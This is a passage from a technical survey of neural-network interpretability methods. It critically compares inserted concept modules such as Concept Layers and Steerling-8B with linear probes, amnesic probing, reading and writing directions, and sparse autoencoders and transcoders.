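where μ is the average activation and I − M†M selects the part that the module discards. Any fall in accuracy that remains comes mainly from information that varies between inputs. Bidusa and Markovitch give no results for the module before retraining, so the size of the loss that their distillation repaired is unknown.

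Distillation can repair much larger changes than a single module makes. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes replacing every feedforward block in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with a different kind of network and training the result to imitate the original. Perplexity recovered almost completely on text similar to the distillation data, and most other benchmark scores came within a few points of the original's. Good performance after distillation is therefore weak evidence that a modified network computes its answers as the original did. Recovery was weaker elsewhere, which is also a reason to test a retrained suffix on texts unlike its training data.

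### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of inputs a network gets right, while agreement is the share on which the modified network gives the same answer as the original. Two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of inputs if they never make mistakes on the same input. Two networks with accuracies p and q agree on a share of inputs between p + q − 1 and 1 − |p − q|.

Bidusa and Markovitch measured both, first with a new classifier for each network and then with the original host's classifier attached to the modified network. The table shows the results for a single Concept Layer with task-agnostic concepts.

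| Task | Original accuracy (%) | New classifier: accuracy (%) | New classifier: agreement (%) | Original classifier: accuracy (%) | Original classifier: agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.63 | 91.78 | 95.57 | 90.91 | 95.92 |
| Yelp | 90.78 | 90.44 | 94.28 | 87.66 | 91.51 |
| DBpedia | 98.25 | 98.39 | 98.86 | 98.06 | 98.91 |

On AG News, accuracy with the new classifier rose by 0.15 points, but 4.43% of the answers changed, about 30 times the change in accuracy. With the original classifier, accuracy was lower and agreement with the original network slightly higher. The new classifier is therefore the better choice for classifying news, though there is a small reason to prefer the old one for studying the original network.

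Yelp reviews have only two possible labels, so when the original and modified networks disagree, exactly one of them is right. With the new classifier, they disagree on 5.72% of reviews, and the modified network is 0.34 points less accurate. It therefore gets about 3.0% of reviews wrong that the original got right, and 2.7% right that the original got wrong. With the original classifier, these shares are 5.8% and 2.7%. The new classifier thus avoids almost half of the errors the module introduced, adding to the compensation from the retrained suffix.

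Some of the disagreement may come from the new classifiers. Two classifiers trained separately on the unmodified host would probably also disagree on some inputs, and measuring how often would give a baseline. Using the original classifier avoids this problem because both networks share it.

It also gave better results with task-specific concepts. On Yelp, accuracy with one such module was 89.50% and agreement was 94.41%. However, Bidusa and Markovitch trained the suffix of the task-agnostic versions on Wikipedia text alone, and added the task's training texts for the task-specific ones. The improvement may come from those texts rather than the concepts.

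Two networks can agree on every test input and still use different information. In the review example, if the first and third coordinates had the same sign in every test review, the retrained suffix would agree with the original on all of them. They would disagree only on reviews where the signs differ.

### When the host learns with the module in place

A module also changes what the prefix encodes if the two train together. Suppose a bottleneck in the earlier two-unit layer keeps only the wheel direction, (0.6, 0.8). The error signal passed back through the module is always a multiple of (0.6, 0.8), so it can't train the prefix to use the fur direction. If the task depends on fur, training can still lower the error by making the wheel score vary with fur, which makes the module's "wheel" label wrong. This is why builders who train a module with its host usually need concept labels too.

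Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used labels on a very large scale. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. The concept module sits between the last layer and the output head, where it splits the activation a into three parts:

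a = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of learned vectors for 33,732 known concepts, which had names before training. The second, û, is a similar sum for 101,196 unknown concepts that the model finds during training. The residual ε is a minus both sums.

Because the output head is linear, the score of any token y is also a sum of three parts:

k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the head's vector for that token. As with the senses of a Backpack, a person can therefore calculate what any concept adds to any token's score.

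This attribution is exact, as Madsen and colleagues say, but it would be just as exact with random concept vectors, because the residual makes up any difference. A builder could write the same equation for a frozen model that had never been trained on concept labels. In normal use, the module passes on the activation it receives unchanged, so it can influence the host only through training.

### How the labels shape Steerling-8B

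To obtain labels, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into a list of concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the full training text. People who saw only the words typical of a concept rated how well its name fit them. The list's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. The ratings covered only 34 concepts and tested the list before any model used it.

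Each label applies to a passage, but the module scores every token. Training therefore uses the probability that the concept is active on at least one of the passage's masked tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training uses the resulting error to update both the host and the module, which pushes the host to encode the listed concepts.

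Two other techniques affect what the output head learns to use. Dropout randomly removes some of the residual during training, so the network relies less on it. Teacher forcing sometimes replaces the predicted known concepts with the true labels, which makes it harder for extra information to leak into the predicted scores. Two more loss terms train only the unknown concepts. One makes them reconstruct what the known concepts leave out, and the other discourages overlap between the two groups.

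Tests on small models, with about 1.5 billion parameters, show that these choices can change what a concept means without changing performance. In one version, the share of training steps with true labels fell from 100% to 50%, and in another it fell to zero. The two did equally well on language tests. But when a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's most strongly promoted tokens matched its name, the first version averaged about 3.7 and the second about 2.6.

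### The cost of the module

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 GPUs for about 21 days, and then on another 150 billion tokens. The module accounts for about 4% of its parameters. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% across seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, and five comparable models averaged about 45%. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so neither comparison isolates the module's effect on scores.

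For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module, including ordinary models that predict the next token. They conclude that the module worsens performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. The experiments are too small to establish this for Steerling-8B. Their largest target compute budget was about 50 times their smallest, but Steerling-8B used almost 250 times as much compute as the largest. Its error was also somewhat higher than predicted from the small models, at 2.72 instead of 2.61. There is no 8-billion-parameter model without the module to compare it with.

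Removing the residual hurts performance more clearly, since every prediction then has to pass through the known and unknown concepts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, this lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a text, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%. The loss was large even though the host learned with the strict bottleneck from the start, and Madsen and colleagues kept the residual.

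### How much the concepts explain

After the second stage of training, the concept module accounted for 87.6% of the output scores, measured by the absolute sizes of the contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual. This figure counts known and unknown concepts together. If known concepts contributed 1, unknown concepts 7 and the residual 2, the module's share would be 80%, but the known concepts' share would be only 10%.

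The average error in detecting known concepts was 0.002, which is also hard to interpret because almost every concept is absent from any one passage. If a typical passage has ten of the 33,732 concepts, a module that gave every concept the same probability regardless of the text would have an error of about 0.0027.

Steering is a more direct test of whether the network uses the concepts. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the activations in several layers and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, once for how strongly it expressed the concept and once for its quality.

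| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, first stage | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt, first stage | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, first stage | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, second stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The vectors clearly affect what the model writes. But after the first stage, about a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of steering during training, which meant the host had not been trained on the altered activations. They added short training phases in which the module had to detect an added concept and the model had to produce words associated with it. In a separate comparison on 10 billion tokens, these phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and left other abilities almost unchanged.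 Having a module in place from the start was therefore not enough to make the network respond well to edits without training that included them.

Later training can undo some of the separation between concepts. Measured overlap between known and unknown concepts fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the second stage, then rose to 2.863 after instruction training, even though the concept loss terms stayed in place. Anyone who checked the module before instruction training would need to check it again afterwards.

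### Does it matter when the module arrives?

Madsen and colleagues argue that a module works best when it is present while the host forms its representations, because later training has to reorganize representations that already exist. This is plausible, but their experiments don't compare early and late insertion. The concept module's share of the output scores rose from 62% to 85% during the first stage of a single run, in which the module was present throughout.

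A direct test of early insertion would insert the same module into checkpoints from one host's training and continue training each for the same number of tokens. Copies without the module would show which changes come from the extra training alone. If early insertion is better, the concepts should match their names more closely at the same level of performance. Rombach and colleagues examined 20 SqueezeNet checkpoints, but their study doesn't test this because they kept the host fixed at each checkpoint. Their modules showed how the host's representation changed during training but did not affect it.

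## Comparison with linear probes

A person can read a concept from a network without inserting anything into it. A linear probe takes the same activation a that an inserted module would receive and computes a weighted sum of its numbers for each possible label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes with the formula

p = softmax(Wa + b),

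where W has one row of weights per label, b has one constant per label, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. In the two-unit layer from earlier, a probe might use the wheel direction (0.6, 0.8) for "wheel" and a constant score of 0 for "no wheel". The activation (1.4, 0.2) then has a wheel score of 1, which gives "wheel" a probability of 0.73.

Training adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct label. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. Alain and Bengio also block the error signal from reaching the host, so the probe measures the host without changing it.

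When linear probes were trained to predict an image's class from each layer of a trained ResNet-50, their error on ImageNet fell from 99% for the raw image to 31% after the last block. The last block's output can't contain more information about the image than the image itself, so the network must have made the class easier to read with a weighted sum. A probe therefore measures how accessible a property is, rather than how much information about it the layer contains.

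### What writing back adds

A Concept Layer reads its input through a set of linear readouts, c = Ma. The supervised layer from Losch's group computes Wa + b with weights trained on labeled pixels, as a probe would, and post-hoc concept bottlenecks often get their concept vectors from linear classifiers. Any doubt about what a probe's score means therefore also applies to these modules' scores.

A linear probe produces scores only for a person to read, and the suffix still receives a. A Concept Layer replaces a with M†c, computed from its scores c, so a person can edit the scores and limit what the suffix receives. However, this discards the residual and requires retraining the suffix.

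*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, lists probing among the methods for finding where a model holds information. Methods for changing the model's behavior are in a separate category.

### When the probe learns the property itself

A probe has its own trained weights, so it can score well by learning the task instead of reading what the host has computed. Suppose the task is to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. If the activation only identifies the word, a flexible probe can memorize each word's usual part of speech and be right most of the time, even if the host has not analyzed the sentence.

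Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. Their host was ELMo, an early language model, and the results below are for its first layer.

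| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorize almost any labels. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe, did not reliably help.

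Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were 96.6% accurate, slightly less than on its first, but their selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because it makes words easier to identify.

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the host really encodes the property, but random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control task unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorize each word's label.

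*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels, is misleading. Its method prompts the host instead of training a separate classifier on the host's activations. The method predicted random labels with 74.48% accuracy, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The results conflict because the random labels depend on which word is present, and the host represents that information. The method's success in predicting random labels can therefore come partly from the host.

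*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be sent to someone who has the activations. It reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require careful tuning of the probe's size.

A control is most informative when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position. To test this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled data. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and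 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Using only linear probes limits memorization, but it makes a failed probe weak evidence that the information is missing. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In some runs the network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. A concept projection with a linear reading step would miss this information too.

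### Comparing with a random network

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the host learned the property in training, because untrained layers can also make a property easier to read. Alain and Bengio put probes in an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, with random weights in every layer. The probes' error still fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network.

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measure how much of the variation in a convolutional layer's input a linear decoder can rebuild from the layer's output. As a reference, they give the layer random weights, pass the same inputs through it and train a new decoder. The difference between the two results estimates the effect of the trained weights. This effect varied across nine networks trained on ImageNet.

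They also checked whether the result depended on the decoder. Larger, nonlinear decoders reconstructed more of the input when a layer compressed it. But in 18 of 20 cases, the widest decoder gave the same result as the linear one on whether trained or random weights preserved more of the input.

A random network differs from a trained one in many ways, so the gap alone doesn't show what training changed. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore copied one property of the trained weights at a time into random weights. Copying the singular vectors (the directions the weights act along) improved the reconstruction in 11 of 13 models, while copying the singular values (how strongly the weights act along each direction) tended to make it worse.

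Their study concerns the whole input, but a builder can use the same reference for a single concept, as with invertible maps. If a probe reads the concept better from a random copy of the host than from the trained host, this doesn't show that training failed, because the trained network may have learned to discard the concept. SqueezeNet learned to discard background color in the experiments by Rombach's group.

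### Does freezing the encoder solve the problem?

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, proposes a way to avoid crediting the host with something the probe has learned. The host is V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts the activations for hidden parts of a video. Liu freezes it and trains a quantizer on its activations alone. The quantizer replaces each activation with the nearest of eight learned vectors, called symbols. Liu argues that because this training uses no labels, any structure in the symbols comes entirely from V-JEPA 2.

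Training without labels does more to justify this conclusion than freezing the host does, because the quantizer has no labels to memorize. Freezing is not enough, since one of Hewitt and Liang's probes read fixed ELMo activations and still learned random labels with 92.8% accuracy. Training without labels also avoids the risk that a language model attached to describe the activations could write a plausible description from its own knowledge.

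But a quantizer would divide a cloud of points into groups even if the points were evenly spread. Liu acknowledges that the quantizer's tendency to form clusters and the number of symbols both affect the result, so the word "entirely" is too strong.

The experiments compared how often each symbol appeared in videos of actions chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or the timing of motion. The frequencies differed significantly in all three comparisons. Liu used Gaussian noise as a baseline, but noise contains no information about the videos. An untrained encoder would preserve some of that information, so its symbols might also differ between actions. The experiment therefore needs V-JEPA 2 with random weights as a baseline.

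The effects were also small. The symbols carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the action. Liu compares this with the 3 bits that eight symbols could carry, but distinguishing two equally common categories takes only 1 bit. The symbols carried at most about 12% of even that amount. The actions can also differ in their settings and objects, so the experiments don't show that any symbol stands for grasp angle. Since the symbols don't feed back into V-JEPA 2, the results can't show whether the model uses the distinctions they record.

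### When the network doesn't use what the probe finds

Testing use requires changing the activation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the activations and measure how much worse the network becomes at its main task. If the property lies along a single direction v of length 1, the removal is

T(a) = a − (v·a)v.

The inserted module is small and the suffix is frozen, so the result applies to the original network. Elazar and colleagues found that real language models don't necessarily use a property that a probe detects accurately, as was the case with the earlier suffix that computed only the fur score.

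It is difficult to remove the property and nothing else. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to detect the property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this until new classifiers can't detect the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two alternatives. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average activation of that class and the average of the others. LEACE is more elaborate and provably removes all linear information about the property.

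The host was BERT, a language model that predicts words in a text. The properties were each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence and its part of speech, with parts of speech divided into either 45 fine or 12 coarse categories. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each removal and after removing the same number of random directions.

| Word prediction accuracy (%) | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
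|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.60 | 72.95 |
| Random, same number as INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random, same number as mean projection | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random, same number as LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

In the first two columns, INLP almost destroyed BERT's ability to predict words, but removing random directions did more damage, so these results don't show that BERT uses either property. INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for fine parts of speech. Activations in the standard version of BERT have only 768 numbers, so removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing of them.

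Mean projection removed only 41 and 45 directions for the same properties. Removing as many random directions barely changed accuracy, so the drops to 79.49% and 65.39% are good evidence that BERT uses these properties or something closely tied to them. Accuracy also fell where one would expect. After mean projection removed the coarse parts of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs stayed the same.

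Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the modified model the correct labels for the missing property. After mean projection, this raised accuracy to between 96.75% and 96.81%. They take this recovery as evidence that losing the property caused the drop. But accuracy rose above the original 94.12%, so the labels did more than replace the lost information.

### Reading directions and writing directions

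An example shows why INLP has to remove so much. Suppose a layer with two units records a boat by adding (1, 0) to the activation and water by adding (1, 1). A picture with an amount α of boat and β of water then has the activation (α + β, β).

The direction that reads boats correctly is (1, −1), because (α + β) − β = α, but the direction that writes boats is (1, 0). Reading with the writing direction would give α + β, so an empty lake would count as a boat. Writing with the reading direction is also wrong, because the smallest change that raises the boat score by 1 is (0.5, −0.5), which adds one unit of boat but also removes half a unit of water.

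A linear classifier looks for the reading direction, which has to be orthogonal to everything else that varies in the activation. INLP removes this direction, (1, −1). The remainder lies along (1, 1) and is proportional to α + 2β, so it still contains information about boats. The next round removes the remainder too, along with all information about water.

Mean projection instead removes the difference between the average activations of pictures with and without boats. If water is equally common in both groups, this difference points along the writing direction, (1, 0). Projecting it out removes the boat completely and leaves the water, (0, β).

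One can also estimate the writing direction from the scores s that a reading direction produces, by measuring how each number in the activation varies with them:

writing direction = cov(a, s) / var(s).

If boats and water occur independently, this gives (1, 0). Both estimates are wrong when concepts occur together. If every boat picture contains one unit of water and the other pictures contain none, the difference between the averages is (2, 1), which mixes boat and water.

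In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) look for both directions together, without labels. They call the reading direction "decoding" and the writing direction "encoding". Their method groups a vision network's activations by direction to find a reading direction and a threshold for each concept. It then estimates the matching writing directions by extending a single-concept estimator to many concepts.

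The method also uses the host network's weights. Training encourages the concept detectors to be undecided on the same activations for which the network is unsure of its answer. This favors concepts that influence the answer over those that are merely present.

On synthetic data with known directions, the method recovered both the reading and writing direction in each pair. On four families of vision networks, its reading directions often matched human concepts better than those of other unsupervised methods. Because the true writing directions in these networks are unknown, Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method's writing directions indirectly with activation maximization, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen direction. The host network needs no retraining, but a person still has to work out what each pair represents.

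The distinction also suggests a remedy for the overshoot in Concept Layers, which is to set a concept vector's coefficient to 0 instead of the concept's score. In the trade example, M† rebuilt the activation (2, 1, 2) from 1.25 times each concept vector, and setting the economy score to 0 gave (2, −1.5, 0). If the economy vector's coefficient is set to 0 instead, the suffix receives (1.25, 0, 0), which is purely about trade. This works only if the concept vectors are writing directions. The module uses them to read, but they are plausible writing directions because they come from running names through the prefix.

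Saurez and colleagues offer some support for taking directions from class names. In the attention heads of LLaMA3-8B, they compared the activations for class names, such as "France", with those for indirect descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On four tasks, the activations for a name were closer to those for descriptions of its own class than to those for descriptions of other classes in 86.0% to 97.6% of heads.

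They also argue that a name must give a feature's direction, because later linear layers can only read a feature along fixed directions. But this doesn't determine the direction for writing the feature, which can differ from the direction for reading it. In the boat example, a later layer can read boats perfectly with (1, −1), although a picture of a boat alone has the activation (1, 0).

### Editing activations through a probe

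A probe can also guide edits. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a probe q on a small set of examples with concept labels. When a person supplies corrected concept values c*, they look for a new activation a* that minimizes

λ · error(q(a*), c*) + distance(a, a*).

The first term makes the probe's reading match the corrected values, the second keeps the new activation close to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. The suffix then computes a new answer from a*. For example, if a network mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, a person might correct "timid" to "fierce" and see whether the answer changes.

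If the probe is linear and has to match the new values exactly, the closest activation is

a* = a + M†(c* − Ma),

with the probe's directions as the rows of M. This is the edit that a Concept Layer makes, except that it keeps the residual. For the trade example, setting the economy score to 0 now gives (2, −1.5, 2). The third coordinate survives, but the overshoot remains, because keeping the change small doesn't make it follow the writing direction.

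Laguna and colleagues define a network's intervenability as the average fall in its prediction error when people replace the concept values. They tested frozen networks by supplying the true concept values, which improved predictions on synthetic data, a dataset of animal photographs and CIFAR-10, but not on chest X-rays.

The results suggest that the X-ray networks may not rely much on the listed concepts. Another possible explanation is that the probe was too inaccurate to guide the edits, which could then fail even if the networks use the concepts. The probe ranked an X-ray with a concept above one without it only 74% of the time on average, compared with 99% for the animal photographs.

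To make edits work better, they finetune the suffix on edited activations, minimizing the error of h(a*) when the edit uses true concept values. The prefix and probe stay fixed, so the probe's readings still describe the original activations. After finetuning, edits to the X-ray networks improved predictions more than edits to a concept bottleneck trained from scratch. Without edits, the finetuned networks also ranked X-rays slightly better, at 80.8% compared with 78.9%.

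These results show that finetuning can make a network easier to correct, but they are weak evidence of how the original network reached its answers. The task was to tell whether an X-ray shows any finding. The concepts were the dataset's 13 other labels, which include specific findings such as edema and fractures, so their true values nearly determine the answer. A suffix trained on edited activations can learn to recover the labels inserted by the edit, even if the original suffix ignored them.

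### ACROS and its host's own activations

Cruz and Aji compared ACROS, which adds word-sense vectors to a language model's last activation, with the model's ordinary activations. Both comparisons test whether a module offers something the host model does not already provide, though neither used a trained probe.

On the earlier test of word meanings, matching by sense activity scored 64.95 and matching by the host's activation scored 63.75. The difference is statistically reliable but small. However, ACROS needs only 32 numbers for this, compared with 960 for the host's activation.

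For steering, "Inserting Interpretable Modules into Trained Neural Networks" repeated the earlier test with substitute words on the host alone. It raised or lowered one number in the activation instead of boosting one sense, and limited the size of the change to match the ACROS edit. In both cases it used the option that worked best for the human answers.

Changing a single number had about 6.2 times the effect on the human substitutes, raising log probability by an average of 0.01024 compared with 0.00164. But it also shifted the model's overall probabilities about 31 times as much, measured by KL divergence. Cruz and Aji conclude that ACROS steers more precisely.

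The comparison doesn't support this, because the two edits had effects of very different sizes. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing changes, so for small edits it grows with the square of the edit's size, while the effect on the substitutes grows roughly in proportion to the edit's size. Making the host edit 6.2 times weaker would therefore match the ACROS effect and reduce the divergence by a factor of about 6.2², from 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, slightly below the 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for ACROS.

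The search was also uneven, because the host edit could use any of 960 numbers in either direction, or 1,920 options, while ACROS had 32 senses. A fair test would give both methods a similar number of options, choose among them without using the human answers, and compare the methods' divergence when their effects are equal.

### When a probe is enough

A linear probe is enough to test whether a layer represents a property linearly, or to monitor that property while the network runs. It is quick to train and does not change the host network's accuracy. A concept projection gives no better evidence for either purpose, because its scores come from the same kind of readout and need the same tests with control labels and random weights.

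To find out whether the original network uses the property, a probe with a removal test or an edit is often better than a module that needs a retrained suffix, because retraining changes the network being tested. The edit should follow the writing direction, and its effect should be compared with that of random changes of the same size.

A probe can't limit what the later layers use. For example, if a lender wants a credit model to decide only from a listed set of concepts, reading those concepts with a probe won't stop the later layers from using other information in the activation. Only a bottleneck can do that, and only to the extent that its scores don't encode anything besides those concepts.

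## Comparison with sparse dictionaries

Training a linear probe requires choosing a property and labeling examples of it, but training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. The SAE learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. People then try to name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it.

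### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation a into one number for each dictionary entry:

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc),

where σ is a function that sets most of the numbers to zero. The result z is the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number in the code and adds them up:

â = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training lowers the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

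The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, the second penalizes active entries, and λ sets the balance.

The penalty on active entries matters because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in many ways. Suppose the dictionary for the earlier two-unit layer holds "wheel" (0.6, 0.8), "fur" (0.8, −0.6) and "water" (0, 1). A picture of a wheel has the activation (0.6, 0.8), which equals 1 × wheel but also 0.75 × fur + 1.25 × water. The entries add up to 1 in the first code and 2 in the second, so the first has the lower penalty.

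Now suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, and σ sets every score below 0.9 to zero. A picture with a wheel and fur has the activation (1.4, 0.2) and the scores 1, 1 and 0.2. Its code is therefore (1, 1, 0), from which the decoder recovers the activation exactly. A picture of water alone still has the false wheel score of 0.8, but the threshold removes it, leaving the correct code (0, 0, 1).

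This encoder still fails when overlapping concepts appear together. A wheel and water together give the vector (0.6, 1.8), and each concept scores 1.8, so the decoder returns (1.08, 3.24) instead of the original vector. A trained encoder can reduce such errors by reading along different directions from those the decoder writes. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats the decoder's directions as the features.

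A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, instead of applying a threshold. With k = 2, it rebuilds the picture of a wheel and fur exactly. For water alone, however, it also keeps the false wheel score of 0.8 and returns (0.48, 1.64). BatchTopK, a later variant, keeps the highest scores across a batch of inputs, so the number of active entries can vary between inputs.

Real dictionaries are much larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a language model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Each dictionary had 73,728 entries, and the average number of entries active at once ranged from 80 to 320.

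### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

An SAE that only produces codes for people to read has no more effect on the host than a probe does. It becomes an inserted module when the suffix receives the reconstruction instead of the activation:

T(a) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Researchers splice an SAE into a network by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, which makes the SAE a bottleneck. The layers after it usually stay frozen, so the increase in the network's loss shows how much the original network relied on information missing from the SAE's code.

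To put this increase on a common scale, researchers also measure the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. The share of loss recovered is

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_host).

Suppose a language model's loss is 2.5 normally, 2.7 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 10.5 when zeros replace them. The SAE then recovers 7.8 / 8 = 97.5% of the loss, even though the increase of 0.2 raises perplexity by 22%. The percentage is high because zeros raise the loss so much. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) reports that its SAEs recovered 97% to 99% of the loss on Gemma-2-2B.

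A user who wants to edit the code without losing anything else can add the reconstruction error back. If â* is the reconstruction from the edited code, the suffix receives

T(a) = â* + (a − â).

Adding the reconstruction error back to the decoder's output makes the module semi-transparent, and without an edit the result is the original activation. Because the decoder is linear, changing entry j from zⱼ to zⱼ* adds (zⱼ* − zⱼ) times that entry's direction to the activation.

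Restoring the error doesn't correct a wrong code. In the example with a wheel and water, reducing the water entry from 1.8 to 0 changes the activation from (0.6, 1.8) to (0.6, 0). A picture of the wheel alone would give (0.6, 0.8).

### Training on the output or on a layer's computation

The reconstruction error counts every dimension equally, whether or not the suffix uses it. Suppose the suffix computes only the fur score, as in an earlier example. An SAE trained on reconstruction still needs an entry for wheels, even though wheels don't affect that score.

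An end-to-end SAE avoids this by training on the network's output. The builder freezes the host, splices in the reconstruction and minimizes

KL(host's output ‖ output with the SAE) + λ Σ |zⱼ|,

where KL is the divergence that ACROS also uses to stay close to its host. In the example, this SAE needs no wheel entry. But the loss no longer requires â to resemble a. The activations (1.4, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.6) lead to the same fur score, so either would do. The entries may then describe activations that the suffix accepts but the prefix never produces. Adding a reconstruction term to the loss limits this. Codebook features also learn from the network's output, but their training changes the host too.

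A transcoder imitates what a layer computes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. The encoder reads the input of a feedforward block m, and the decoder predicts the block's output:

‖m(a) − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

An inserted transcoder replaces the block itself. Suppose a block writes a new direction only when a picture contains both a wheel and fur. One SAE before the block could have entries for "wheel" and "fur", and another after it could have an entry for the combination, but neither would show how the block computes the combination. A transcoder could have a single entry whose encoder adds the wheel and fur scores and subtracts 1, so a person could read the rule from its weights. The original block might reach the same output in another way.

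### Choosing dimensions before or after training

| | Concept Layer | Supervised narrow layer | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the dimensions | The builder, or a search through Wikipedia | The builder | Nobody; they result from training |
| Number in the examples here | 100 | 70 | About 16,000 to 131,000 |
| When they get names | Before insertion | Before training | After training, if at all |
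| What is left over | A residual, which the module drops | A residual, which the module drops | A reconstruction error, which the user can drop or add back |
| Labels needed | Only the concepts' names or texts | Labeled pixels | None for training, but examples or a language model for naming |

A Concept Layer's list is written in advance, which guarantees a dimension for each concept the builder cares about. A lender who worries about politics can put "Politics" on the list. With an SAE, the lender would have to search the dictionary, and might find several entries that partly match or none at all. But the SAE may reveal something that nobody thought to list.

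The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is retrained from a different random start. A feature with a clear meaning is therefore not necessarily a basic unit of the host network.

### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

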